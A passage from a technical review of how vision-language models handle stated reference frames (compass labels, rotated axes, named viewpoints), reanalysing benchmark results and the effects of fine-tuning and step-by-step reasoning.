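| Seeing perfectly, assuming north at the top | 12.5 | 25 | 0 |
| Repeating the direction given for "up" | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Seeing perfectly, counting the wrong way round | 25 | 25 | 25 |

On 100 questions where up is south, a model guessing at random would have less than a two-in-a-million chance of getting every answer wrong. A score of zero would be strong evidence that the model found the targets but applied the wrong reference direction.

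Yin and colleagues don't report how they chose the stated directions, so their printed examples are the only evidence, and it is weak. Three examples define the top of the picture as west, west and east. Two define a pointer's direction as south and northeast. Questions with a pointer therefore include diagonal directions, while questions about "up" may use only the four main directions.

The difference matters because, with four labels, an always-north model's score depends on how well it sees. Suppose it scores *p* on the same kind of picture in image terms and spreads its errors evenly over the other seven directions. The offset is then 0, 2, 4 or 6, so the model can be right only when its reading error is one of those four numbers, and then only a quarter of the time. Its expected score is

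¼ [*p* + (3/7)(1 − *p*)] = (3 + 4*p*)/28.

The table compares this prediction with the published scores, in percent.

| Model | Letters, predicted | Letters, actual | Numbers, predicted | Numbers, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 12.9 | 13.04 | 13.1 | 13.54 |
| LLaVA-13B | 14.0 | 13.95 | 14.1 | 11.82 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14.0 | 14.97 | 14.5 | 13.50 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 17.6 | 19.90 | 17.6 | 18.80 |
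| GPT-4o mini | 15.9 | 15.27 | 16.3 | 16.78 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 18.2 | 21.35 | 16.9 | 17.74 |

The predictions differ from the actual scores by 1.1 points on average, compared with 3.5 points if we assume every model guesses. An always-north habit would therefore explain why the models that locate letters best also do slightly better on the compass version.

The fit is not proof, because if the benchmark used all eight labels, Gemini and Claude 3 Sonnet could have reached their letter scores by applying the stated direction about one time in five and ignoring it otherwise. The models' wrong answers would help decide between the two accounts. With four labels, an always-north model that read the picture correctly would make only errors of 90, 180 or 270 degrees.

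Gemini and GPT-4o mini scored 52.99% and 51.00% on the single-icon questions, where the formula predicts about 20%. Unless the test put north at the top most of the time, both models used the stated direction when the picture had one object. If they ignore or override it, they do so mainly when there is a second object.

### Axes drawn in unusual directions

*MultiView-Bench* (Zhang, Sui and colleagues, 2026) includes a test that can distinguish models that fail to see the stated reference direction from models that see it but default to a habitual one. Each rendered three-dimensional scene has one object at the center and another somewhere around it. Colored rods mark the axes, red for X, green for Y and blue for Z, and a yellow sphere marks the origin. For each axis, the model must say whether the second object lies on the positive side, on the negative side or at the same level. Three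 choices on three axes make 27 possible answers, so guessing scores 3.7%.

These axes work like a compass because they belong to neither the viewer nor the objects. But the frame appears in the picture, and the prompt only explains which color marks which axis and tells the model to use the coordinate system "shown in the images".

For the rotation test, the researchers gave each model a front, a side and a top view of the scene, each showing two of the axes. They turned the axes away from their standard directions in eight steps, up to 180 degrees. The correct answer follows the axes as drawn. Each angle has 100 tasks, and most models did them three times.

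The first row of the table gives what a model would score if it saw perfectly but assumed the standard directions, and the other rows give published accuracy in percent. The calculation assumes that the turn is about a single axis and the objects are spread evenly. For turns up to 90 degrees, a turn of θ degrees then leaves the signs unchanged for a share 1 − θ/90 of the objects, and larger turns leave none unchanged.

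| | 0° | 23° | 45° | 68° | 90° | 113° | 135° | 156° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard directions assumed | 100 | 74 | 50 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 19.7 | 13.0 | 19.0 | 5.7 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 | 23.0 | 19.7 | 8.0 | 5.7 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55.7 | 38.7 | 22.3 | 15.0 | 19.0 | 7.3 | 5.7 | 11.3 | 24.3 |
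| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.3 | 28.6 | 34.4 | 14.2 | 27.0 | 16.3 | 10.0 | 13.0 | 27.3 |
| GPT-5 | 63.7 | 50.7 | 48.7 | 46.0 | 51.0 | 47.0 | 40.0 | 47.3 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.0 | 48.3 | 41.7 | 37.7 | 60.7 | 37.3 | 37.0 | 42.0 | 72.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.7 | 58.3 | 70.3 | 69.3 | 65.0 | 69.0 | 69.0 | 74.0 | 73.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.7 | 71.0 | 75.7 | 71.3 | 78.3 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 76.7 | 82.3 |

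GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 follow the calculated pattern. They got few answers right to begin with, and those correct answers disappeared as the axes rotated. At 180 degrees, Claude Sonnet 4 got nothing right in three runs. Random guessing would get all 300 answers wrong about once in 80,000 attempts. Since guessing would have done better, these models evidently used information from the pictures but interpreted it with the axes in their usual positions.

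Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often ignore the drawn axes and default to the conventional "right-handed" system. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 seem to assume that each axis points where textbooks and modeling software usually put it. "Right-handed" doesn't quite describe this assumption, because a right-handed set of axes stays right-handed when rotated.

The conclusion doesn't hold for the strongest models in the test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.7% with standard axes and 82.3% with axes rotated 180 degrees, where assuming the usual directions would almost always give a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 74.7% and 73.7%. Both models must have read the drawn axes in most cases.

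Seven of the newest models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro) had trouble with slanted axes. They averaged 81% at 0 degrees, 73% at 90, 59% at 135 and 79% at 180. At 135 degrees, GPT-5.6 Sol fell to 66.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.0%. If the models were assuming the usual directions, they would do worst at 180 degrees, so that cannot explain the dip at 135. The geometry is a more likely cause. With upright axes, a model can compare two heights or two horizontal positions, but with slanted axes it has to judge which side of a tilted line an object is on.

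That weakness matters for compass questions with a pointer, because half of the pointers are diagonal if they are evenly spread. A model could treat the arrow as pointing northeast and still place the target wrongly because the arrow slants.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are in between. Their scores collapsed at 135 degrees but partly recovered at 180, as if they read the axes on some tasks and assumed the usual directions on others. The option to reason did not prevent the collapse. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 55.7% to 5.7% even with up to 8,192 reasoning tokens available. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 answered without a reasoning mode.

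With only 100 tasks per angle, differences of a few points mean little. The results also date from mid-2026 at the latest, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released stronger models since.

It is hard to tell here whether a model misses the reference direction or overrides it, because a model that can't read a rod may fall back on the usual direction. When Zhang and colleagues broke the harder three-dimensional version into steps, they found that models could identify the objects and describe their positions within one view, but mostly failed at working out which way each axis pointed in depth. In those cases, models may use the usual direction because they couldn't read the axis, rather than overriding a correct reading. Stating the frame in words avoids this problem because there is no rod to misread.

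### Compass words with new meanings

*MaRiO* (Redmond, Tito Cruz and colleagues, 2026) does define the compass in words. The benchmark has 3,255 four-option questions about rooms and other scenes, each seen by two or three observers (which the study calls agents) from different positions. One task asks about direction and motion from an observer's viewpoint, and its answers are generally compass points. The prompt first defines north as straight ahead of the observer, east as right, south as behind and west as left.

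The researchers then rotated these meanings a quarter turn clockwise, so that north meant right and west meant straight ahead. They counted how often each model chose each compass word and divided that by how often the word was correct. A ratio above 1 means the model overused the word.

Changing what the compass words mean shows whether a model is biased toward a direction or a word. Say a model answers "north" too often when "north" means straight ahead. If the bias is toward straight ahead, the model should overuse "west" once "west" has that meaning. If the bias is toward the word "north", the model should keep overusing it.

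Redmond and colleagues found both patterns. When the prompt redefined direction words, the preferences of LLaVA-Video-7B and Ovis2.5-9B shifted with the new meanings, for instance from north to west, so those models can't have missed the definitions altogether. InternVL3-8B and mPLUG-Owl3 kept favoring the same words, so at least part of their answers came from a preference for the words themselves, regardless of how the prompt defined them.

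Using the definitions was not enough to get the questions right. LLaVA-Video-7B scored 25.6% and Ovis2.5-9B 27.1%, compared with 23.9% for InternVL3-8B, 27.5% for mPLUG-Owl3 and 21.7% for random choice. All four are close to guessing, so the words they favor reflect how they guess more than how they reason. The test also measures overall frequencies rather than answers to individual questions. Comparing each question's answers under both sets of meanings would show whether a model changed the ones it should have.

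Stronger models did better on the same task with the ordinary meanings. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.5% and GPT-5.1 scored 32.3%, while people scored 64.7%. Redmond and colleagues sorted 23 wrong human answers from all five of the benchmark's tasks, and in 13 of them the person had rotated, mirrored, reversed or reordered a direction. People also find it hard to convert directions from one viewpoint to another, so errors of this type in a model don't necessarily mean it disregarded the reference frame.

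In another test, they mirrored each image and swapped "left" and "right" in the text, which leaves the problem as hard as before. Across 15 open models, between 22% and 32% of answers switched between correct and incorrect. Part of that is expected noise from models near chance. But in navigation questions, accuracy shifted more when the text named directions than when they only mirrored the picture, which again points to habits with particular words.

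### The viewpoint models fall back on

A model's default reference frame is easiest to see when the question doesn't name one. Lee and colleagues asked models questions such as "Is the basketball to the left of the car?" as the ball moved around the car. At each position, they compared the model's probability of saying "yes" with an ideal curve that is highest when the ball lies exactly in the named direction and falls to zero on the opposite side. They drew one curve for the camera's left, one for the car's own left and one for the left of a woman standing in the scene. The table shows the distance between the model's answers and each curve, averaged over the four directions. A lower score means a closer match, and random answers score about 46.

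| Model | Camera's viewpoint | Car's (or other object's) own viewpoint | Woman's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 15.8 | 54.3 | 51.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 20.8 | 45.7 | 43.1 |
| GPT-4o | 35.1 | 50.9 | 51.3 |

Six of the nine models preferred the camera's viewpoint, as English speakers usually do. The other three showed no clear preference and also had trouble identifying which objects were in the scene. GPT-4o's preference was strong for left and right but weak for front and back.

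Answering from the camera's viewpoint is reasonable when a question doesn't specify one, but it is an error when the question names another. When Lee and colleagues added a phrase such as "From the car's viewpoint", GPT-4o averaged about 51% accuracy for the car's and the woman's viewpoints, compared with 78.3% for the camera's. The open model MiniCPM-V also averaged 51% for those two viewpoints, compared with 72.4% for the camera's.

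Lee and colleagues describe these results as close to chance, which is about 50% for yes-or-no questions. But the fixed-north problem applies here too. The car and the woman face sideways in every picture, so their "left" is a quarter turn from the camera's. The answers from the camera's viewpoint and the requested viewpoint match for 18 of the ball's 36 positions, so a model that perceived every picture correctly but always answered from the camera's viewpoint would also score 50%.

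A test can separate the two possibilities by setting the reference direction a half turn from the camera's view, like putting south at the top of a compass. A model that keeps using the camera's view will then reverse its answers, while one that guesses will sometimes be right. LLaVA's complete failure on opposed views in Leonard and Murray's test therefore pointed to use of the camera's viewpoint rather than guessing. Lee and colleagues' setup can't settle the question for GPT-4o, because a model that tried to follow the instruction but failed to see which way the car faces would also score about 50%.

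Naming the viewpoint sometimes made answers worse even when the model already used that viewpoint by default. When the question specified the camera's viewpoint, InternLM-XComposer2's accuracy fell by 7 points, to 85.6%, and LLaVA-1.5-13B's fell by 15 points, to 51.6%. The added phrase apparently interfered with a default that already worked. So a drop in accuracy after a reference frame is stated doesn't always mean the model failed to convert from one frame to another.

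The default also carries over into other languages. Hausa speakers differ from English speakers on front and behind, while Tamil speakers keep the English front but swap left and right. Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4o translated questions in 109 languages, and its answers in both Hausa and Tamil fitted the English convention best. Their distance from the English pattern was 41.0 in Hausa and 40.4 in Tamil, compared with 53.0 and 55.2 from the patterns that speakers of those languages prefer. Machine translation may have made the questions less natural, but the result is what one would expect if the models learned their convention mostly from English captions written from the viewer's perspective.

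Chen and colleagues argue that a robot shouldn't depend on people to specify a viewpoint, because they rarely do. Their system describes the plant's position from both the observer's and the sofa's viewpoints, labeling each. This keeps it from choosing a frame without telling the user, but doesn't help when a model disregards the frame the user has chosen.

### When removing the picture does no harm

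Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Allocentric Perceiver*, suspected that the camera's view interferes with answers from another viewpoint. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B with and without the pictures on ViewSpatial-Bench, which asks questions from the camera's or a person's viewpoint. Removing the pictures lowered performance by 14.80% on camera questions but raised it by 1.12% on questions from a person's viewpoint. InternVL2.5-8B, another open model, behaved similarly.

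Wang and colleagues conclude that the camera's view conflicts with the viewpoint the question requires, and they trace the conflict to the mixed use of "left" in training captions. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that the pictures did not help. The 1.12% gain without the pictures is too small to show that they did harm. With them, the model scored between 26% and 36% on the three person-viewpoint tasks, where guessing would score 25%, so its scores had little room to fall.

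Their results on another benchmark are better evidence of a wrong reference frame. One task in 3DSRBench requires a model to tell an object's own left from its right. Guessing would average 50%, but every model scored lower without help. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 698 answers, and guessing on that many would score between 46.3% and 53.7% about 95% of the time. Only GPT-5-mini scored within that range, just above the lower end.

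The table also shows the results when the researchers changed the viewpoint for the model. Their method uses separate programs to find the objects and estimate their 3D positions. It then works out which way the reference object faces and recalculates the other positions from that object's viewpoint. The model receives only text, with coordinates that measure distance to the right, down and forward, so it has to check whether one number is negative to tell left from right. The scores are in percent.

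| Model | With the picture | With calculated positions and no picture |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.2 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 38.8 | 63.3 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 36.7 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 44.7 | 66.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.1 | not tested |
| GPT-5-mini | 46.4 | not tested |

A model that always answered from the camera's viewpoint would score below 50% if most of the reference objects faced the viewer, because their left is then the viewer's right. If two-thirds of the objects faced the camera, it would score about 35%. The scores alone can't confirm this explanation because the study doesn't break them down by the direction the object faces.

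The gains show that the larger models could answer many of these questions once separate programs had converted the frame. They don't show whether the models had failed to detect which way the reference object faces or had detected it and used the camera's direction instead, because the programs handle both steps. Some of the remaining errors may come from those programs. When the reference object isn't a person, the method determines which way it faces by querying the vision-language model itself with several phrasings of the question and taking a vote.

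If the picture interfered with the reasoning, putting it back should lower the scores again. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving two models the calculated positions and the picture together. On the left-or-right task, Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 52.6% to 45.7%, while Qwen2.5-VL-32B barely changed, from 61.6% to 61.0%. The picture may have pulled the smaller model back toward the camera's view, but the larger one kept to the stated frame when it had the positions.

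## Does targeted training or step-by-step reasoning close the gap?

The explanations predict different results from training a model on compass questions or having it write out its steps. If the model has simply seen too few examples, training on tens of thousands of questions with correct answers should raise its score. If it struggles to combine a pointer, a target and a compass label, training on answers alone may do little, while worked solutions should help. If the image encoder loses the direction, training only the language model shouldn't help much. If the encoder preserves the direction but the model doesn't use it, a fairly small number of examples might be enough.

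### Retraining LLaVA on compass questions

Yin and colleagues trained LLaVA-7B further on 71,552 relative compass questions about icons. They first paired each question with only the correct option. They then repeated the training with general examples mixed in, drawn at random from the data Liu and colleagues used to train LLaVA-1.5. Finally, they replaced the bare answers with worked solutions. The table gives accuracy on the benchmark's test questions of the same type, where guessing scores 12.5%.

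| Compass training data | General examples added | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none (the original model) | none | 11.90 |
| answers only | none | 10.69 |
| answers only | 20,000 | 20.87 |
| answers only | 40,000 | 31.05 |
| answers only | 60,000 | 24.50 |
| answers only | 80,000 | 15.93 |
| answers only | 100,000 | 19.45 |
| worked solutions | none | 34.78 |
| worked solutions | 40,000 | 53.43 |

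The second row seems to be strong evidence that the model didn't just lack examples, because its score fell by a point after training on 71,552 of them. Yin and colleagues conclude that the model struggles to learn the rules of orientation from options alone. But they don't report how the retrained model scored on its training questions, so it is unclear whether it learned those and failed to generalize or never learned them.

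The rows below it suggest that the training process was part of the problem. Adding 40,000 of the general examples tripled the score. These examples can't have filled a gap in LLaVA's knowledge, because they contain no compass lessons and LLaVA had already trained on them. A long run of near-identical questions with one-letter answers may give a model a bad habit that more varied material prevents.

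The scores then fall, and rise again at 100,000. Yin and colleagues attribute the peak at 40,000 to a favorable mix of about two compass questions to one general example. The margin of error on a score of 31% is about 1.4 points, so the differences are too large to come from the chance selection of test questions, but they could still come from random variation in training. The paper reports one score per mixture, and two runs on the same data can produce different scores, especially when training is unstable. Repeating each run a few times would show whether 40,000 is a real optimum.

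The effect of the worked solutions is more convincing because they added 24 points without the general examples and 22 points with them.

### What a worked solution adds

One printed solution answers the question about the pointing finger with a person above it. The finger points to the bottom of the picture, which is northeast in this question, and the solution then gives every other direction in the picture a compass name. The person is at the top, which is labeled southwest, so the solution selects option H.

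The model writes out a complete list of new names and looks up one entry instead of subtracting, so it doesn't have to hold an offset in its internal state while it searches for the target. This fits the view that combining the steps is the hard part.

Besides teaching the steps, a worked solution trains the model to read both directions from the picture, because it states separately that the finger points down and that the person is at the top. A bare answer gives the model only one letter to learn from, and an error in that letter could come from misreading the pointer, misreading the target or relabelling the directions wrongly. The original LLaVA-7B read both directions poorly, scoring 14.08% on which way an icon points and 27.27% on where one icon lies relative to another. With those readings, even perfect relabelling would have given a score of only about 13% on the full question.

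So better reasoning alone can't explain the retrained model's 53.43%. If the model made no mistakes in relabelling and read both directions equally well, it would have needed to get each one right about 72% of the time, assuming independent errors and random guesses when a reading fails. LLaVA's usual training leaves the image encoder unchanged. If Yin and colleagues did the same, which they don't specify, much of the information about direction must have been in the encoder's output before retraining.

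The model may instead have memorized the icons. The paper lists separate training and test pictures for letters, but only totals for icons. If the same arrows and fingers appear in both sets, a model could memorize which way each drawing points without learning to see direction in a new one. The benchmark's 5,120 number questions have no training set and could have helped test this, but the paper reports no scores on them after retraining.

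Even the best result leaves nearly half the answers wrong, and it comes from one small model that scored at chance before training. The same training might have quite different effects on a model like Gemini 1.5, which could often place one letter relative to another but failed when the labels changed.

### When a small balanced set is enough

Models can learn simple positions from few examples. In *Synthetic Stimuli, Real Gains*, Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025) trained several models to say which of nine regions of a picture contains an object. Each of the 1,296 training pictures showed one shape on a black background, and every position was equally common. Before training, the four models that write their answers scored between 42% and 67% on such pictures. After training, they scored between 96% and 100% on combinations of color and shape that were not in the training set. Most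 of them came close to their best scores with about 130 examples.

The researchers also compared this training with training on COCO photographs. The table gives accuracy in percent on COCO test photographs, averaged over five runs. Guessing would score 11%.

| Model | Before | 1,296 synthetic pictures | 1,296 balanced photographs | 161,086 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30 | 43 | 67 | 0 |
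| LLaVA-OneVision | 45 | 65 | 64 | 26 |
| Molmo | 37 | 58 | 45 | 6 |
| Qwen2-VL | 39 | 60 | 61 | 20 |

Training on the largest set hurt performance most. LLaVA-NeXT produced empty replies afterward, and LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL did best on objects in the center, where most objects in the photographs are. Training on balanced photographs helped every model, so the use of real pictures wasn't the cause. The compass questions have balanced answers, so the same imbalance can't explain LLaVA-7B's 10.69%. But a collapsed score doesn't prove that a model can't learn a task. LLaVA-NeXT scored zero after training on the largest set, yet it learned the same task from a set less than a hundredth of the size.

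In a wider study, *VisionFoundry*, Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2026) generated 10,000 synthetic examples for ten perception skills, including spatial understanding. Training on them also produced consistent gains in three base models. In tests by Wasi and colleagues, however, further training strongly improved performance on structured questions but gave little benefit, or did harm, when the model had to write its own answer.

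Training has helped less with rotation. When Niu and colleagues trained a model further to recognize rotated photographs, it became much better at spotting upside-down ones but no better at telling a 90-degree rotation from a 270-degree one. During training, its scores on those two rotations oscillated, one rising as the other fell. Compass questions depend on the same distinction between clockwise and anticlockwise.

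### Rules and patterns in a small language model

A high score after training doesn't show that a model has learned the rule. Andreakis and colleagues tested this with text alone, using Cohn and Blackwell's 5,760 questions about walkers beside lakes, parks, roads and islands. Before training, Gemma 3 1B scored 4.38%, mostly repeating a direction from the question. Training on about 78% of the questions raised its score to 100%.

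They then left out particular kinds of question to see what the model had learned.

| Left out of training | Accuracy on what was left out (%) |
|---|---|
| the verbs "unicycling" and "perambulating" | 100 |
| the subject "she is" | 100 |
| the road template | 100 |
| all questions with one particular answer, such as north | 93.89 |
| all templates except the first lake question | 58.73 |
| all questions that mention northeast or southwest | 33.33 |

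The 58.73% score combines very different results across questions. In the lake question, the answer is always the opposite of the shore's direction, and the model applied that rule to every question. It was almost perfect on the other lake question and the park and road questions, where the opposite is also correct. It scored 0% on the two island questions, where the sea lies in the same direction as the shore, giving the exact opposite of the right answer.

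Andreakis and colleagues reasonably call this a shortcut, although nothing in the training examples contradicted it. A person would have avoided the error by knowing what an island is, but this model evidently didn't use that knowledge.

The results on the withheld directions are more informative. Anyone who knows the order of the compass points should be able to apply a rule such as "take the opposite" to northeast. But the model scored 0% on the island questions, where it repeated the walker's heading, and 50% on the rest. It had learned to connect particular words rather than to work out positions on the eight-point compass. New verbs caused no trouble because the pattern did not depend on them.

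The model's accuracy on road questions depended heavily on which other templates it was trained on. It got 100% after training on all five other templates, but only 13.96% after training on one lake template, the park template and one island template. Andreakis and colleagues credit the 100% to the phrase "side of" in the park questions, but the model had seen those questions both times. A likelier cause is the two templates in which the walker turns back. Like the road question, which mentions which way the road runs, they contain an extra clause that doesn't affect the answer.

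Other ways of supplying examples did much worse. The untrained model scored 11.43% with 16 solved questions in the prompt and 20.00% with 400. Training on two general sets of spatial puzzles gave at best 14.43%. More spatial data therefore isn't enough, at least for a model this small, unless the examples resemble the questions.

The researchers finally built a training set with new names and verbs and reworded versions of each template, and the model again reached 100%. Three other small models trained on the same data rose from between 13.00% and 21.88% to 100%. But the researchers revised the set in stages based on which benchmark questions the model still missed, so the final score measures how well the training covers this benchmark. They also did each training run only once. The compass benchmark's 53.43% raises the same doubt, because its training and test questions share one format.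 Withholding a compass label or a type of icon from training would be a much stronger test.

### Asking for steps without training

Asking a model to reason step by step teaches it nothing new, so it is an easy way to test whether models know the steps but skip them. When Yin and colleagues added "think step by step" to their prompt, the original LLaVA-7B still answered directly and did worse. Frey's six wordings for the landscape test made no clear difference. Wang and Xu found signs that step-by-step prompts can weaken the influence of position inside the model, though their measurement is open to doubt.

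Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of step-by-step prompts in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*. They tested 17 models on 13 spatial benchmarks, covering relations in single images, depth, several views of a scene and movement. Each model answered once with a plain instruction and once when told to write out its thinking first.

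They put the average loss from written reasoning at 3%. Their published averages for seven general-purpose open models give a loss of 2.5 points, ranging from 0.6 for InternVL3-8B to 4.5 for InternVL3.5-38B. The table shows some of the results behind the averages, in percent. Each cell lists the result for direct answers first, then for written reasoning.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GPT-4o |
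|---|---|---|---|
| VSR (spatial relations in one picture) | 85.4 / 81.8 | 87.6 / 85.4 | 80.9 / 84.5 |
| 3DSRBench (three-dimensional relations and orientation) | 55.4 / 57.1 | 59.7 / 61.7 | 61.8 / 63.2 |
| MindCube (one scene from several viewpoints) | 35.1 / 30.8 | 42.5 / 39.9 | 47.2 / 43.5 |
| OmniSpatial (mixed, including other viewpoints) | 45.2 / 40.4 | 49.5 / 47.7 | 46.4 / 45.7 |
| All 13 benchmarks | 62.7 / 59.7 | 67.1 / 64.5 | 65.1 / 65.6 |

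Written reasoning did help all three models slightly on 3DSRBench, whose questions often require working out which way an object faces. But it hurt all three on MindCube, which also requires a change of viewpoint, so the benefit doesn't extend to every question that needs a transformation.

Models trained specifically to reason generally did no better than the model they were built from. Kancheti and colleagues tested eight that other teams had developed from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Seven scored below the original model's 62.68% when answering directly, and the eighth, Vision-G1, beat it by 0.6 points. Six of the eight scored higher when prompted to skip the reasoning, though never by more than 1.84 points. The reasoning prompt lowered GPT-5's score by 0.65 points and raised GPT-5-mini's by 0.08, but both models can reason before answering regardless of the prompt, so they may have reasoned in both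 cases.

To find the cause, the researchers replaced every picture with a plain gray one and added the option "Cannot determine from the image", which was then the right answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 76.4% of the time when answering directly, but only 43.4% when it wrote out its reasoning. When asked where a cave lay relative to some trees, one of the specialized reasoning models described the cave's position in the blank picture, gave coordinates and answered "below". Plausible text can evidently lead a model to answers the picture doesn't support. This is a weaker explanation for the losses on real pictures, which do give the model something to look at.

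Several other tests suggest that written reasoning helps models combine information more than it helps them see:

- *OVO-S-Bench* (2026) compared nine models with and without a thinking mode. Thinking added 3.9 points on average when the model had to integrate several video frames, but cost 1.0 point on questions about the current view.
- The *Technical Report of RoboSpatial Challenge at CVPR 2026* (2026) found that forcing a model to reason improved the tasks that call for it but lowered scores on plain questions about where one object lies from another.
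- In *ActionLens* (2026), step-by-step prompts improved three models' ability to judge where a person is looking, yet lowered the overall scores of both Qwen3.5 models, by 2.2 and 3.0 points.
- *From Hallucination to Grounding* (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 16,384 tokens for reasoning instead of 1,024 and gave other models similar help. It concludes that the extra reasoning did not remove the difficulty of tying answers to the picture in any of them.

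A gain on one question can be misleading, as tests on rotated photographs show. Niu and colleagues found that written reasoning helped every model they tested recognize upside-down pictures. On quarter turns, it raised one Gemini Flash model's accuracy from 30% to 63% at 90 degrees but lowered it from 44% to 19% at 270 degrees. Most of the gain at 90 degrees came from the model choosing that answer more often.

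### Compass headings without a picture

Step-by-step reasoning can work very well when the input is only text. *Conversational Orientation Reasoning* (Huang, 2025) gave a language model a sentence in Traditional Chinese and the grid coordinates of the places mentioned in it. In one example, the speaker is at a metro exit at (5, 4) and says that a restaurant at (6, 4) is on the right. The model must determine which way the speaker is facing.

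The solution takes three steps. The model picks out the landmark and the relation, "right". It subtracts the coordinates to get (1, 0), so the restaurant is to the east. Then it works out that someone with east on the right faces north. If *d* is the landmark's compass direction, counted in quarter turns clockwise from north, and *q* is the relation (front 0, right 1, back 2, left 3), then

heading = (*d* − *q*) mod 4.

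This is close to the calculation in the compass benchmark, but it uses four directions instead of eight and gives both readings in the text. Huang trained Taiwan-LLM-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 3,216 examples. The table gives results in percent, and guessing would score 25%.

| Method | Correct | Replies in the wrong format |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 25.0 | 5.2 |
| Solved examples in the prompt, answers only | 25.9 | 4.7 |
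| Solved examples in the prompt, with steps | 21.1 | 39.2 |
| Training on answers only | 12.8 | 50.4 |
| Training on written steps | 100 | 0 |

Much as with LLaVA, training on answers alone made the model worse, prompting it to reason in steps didn't help, and training it on steps did. Format errors explain much of the two lowest scores. If they all counted as wrong, the model trained only on answers was right in about 26% of its valid replies, which is what guessing gives.

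The comparison favors the last method, though, because Huang trained that model on each step separately before combining them, after finding that training on the whole task at once was unstable. The model trained only on answers did not get this staged training, so the 87-point difference combines the effects of written steps and staged training.

The trained model still scored 98.1% on sentences that a speech recognizer had transcribed with some mistakes, and 94.6% on a grid of a different part of Taipei. The score on the new grid is better evidence that the model learned a rule than a score on the original map, but the new grid is the same size and requires the same three steps. Most errors came in the last step, where the model had the right landmark and compass direction but derived the wrong heading from them.

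The two kinds of result are compatible. In Huang's task, the text supplies every fact, so the written steps can't invent details of a picture, and each step follows a fixed form. Kancheti and colleagues prompted free-form reasoning that had to describe an image. They suspect length matters too. GPT-5-mini's visible reasoning ran to about 350 characters, while Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking wrote about 3,600 and often went back over its own steps. The solutions LLaVA learned in the compass benchmark are short and fixed, at roughly 600 characters.

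### Drawing the frame on the picture

A model can also put an intermediate step into the picture instead of into words. *LeRF* (Xiao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters to mark out a reference frame before answering. Given a question about what lies to a person's left, the model finds the person and predicts four points on the picture: an origin and the tips of three arrows pointing forward, left and up from the person's perspective. A simple program draws the arrows, and the model answers from the marked picture. The model skips this step when the question uses the camera's viewpoint.

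The researchers first taught the models to place the arrows, using pictures of objects and people with known poses. They then used reinforcement learning on about 8,000 viewpoint questions, rewarding the models only for correct final answers. In this second stage they hid the numerical coordinates, so the models had to read the drawn arrows.

The trained models consistently beat the originals on questions from other viewpoints, and deliberately wrong arrows lowered their scores, so they were using the drawings. Xiao and colleagues left the image encoder unchanged, along with the layer that connects it to the language model, so any improvement in judging which way things face came from information the encoder already supplied. However, the arrows mark only an object's own directions. To answer a compass question, the model would still have to match the stated label to one of those directions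 and count round to the target.
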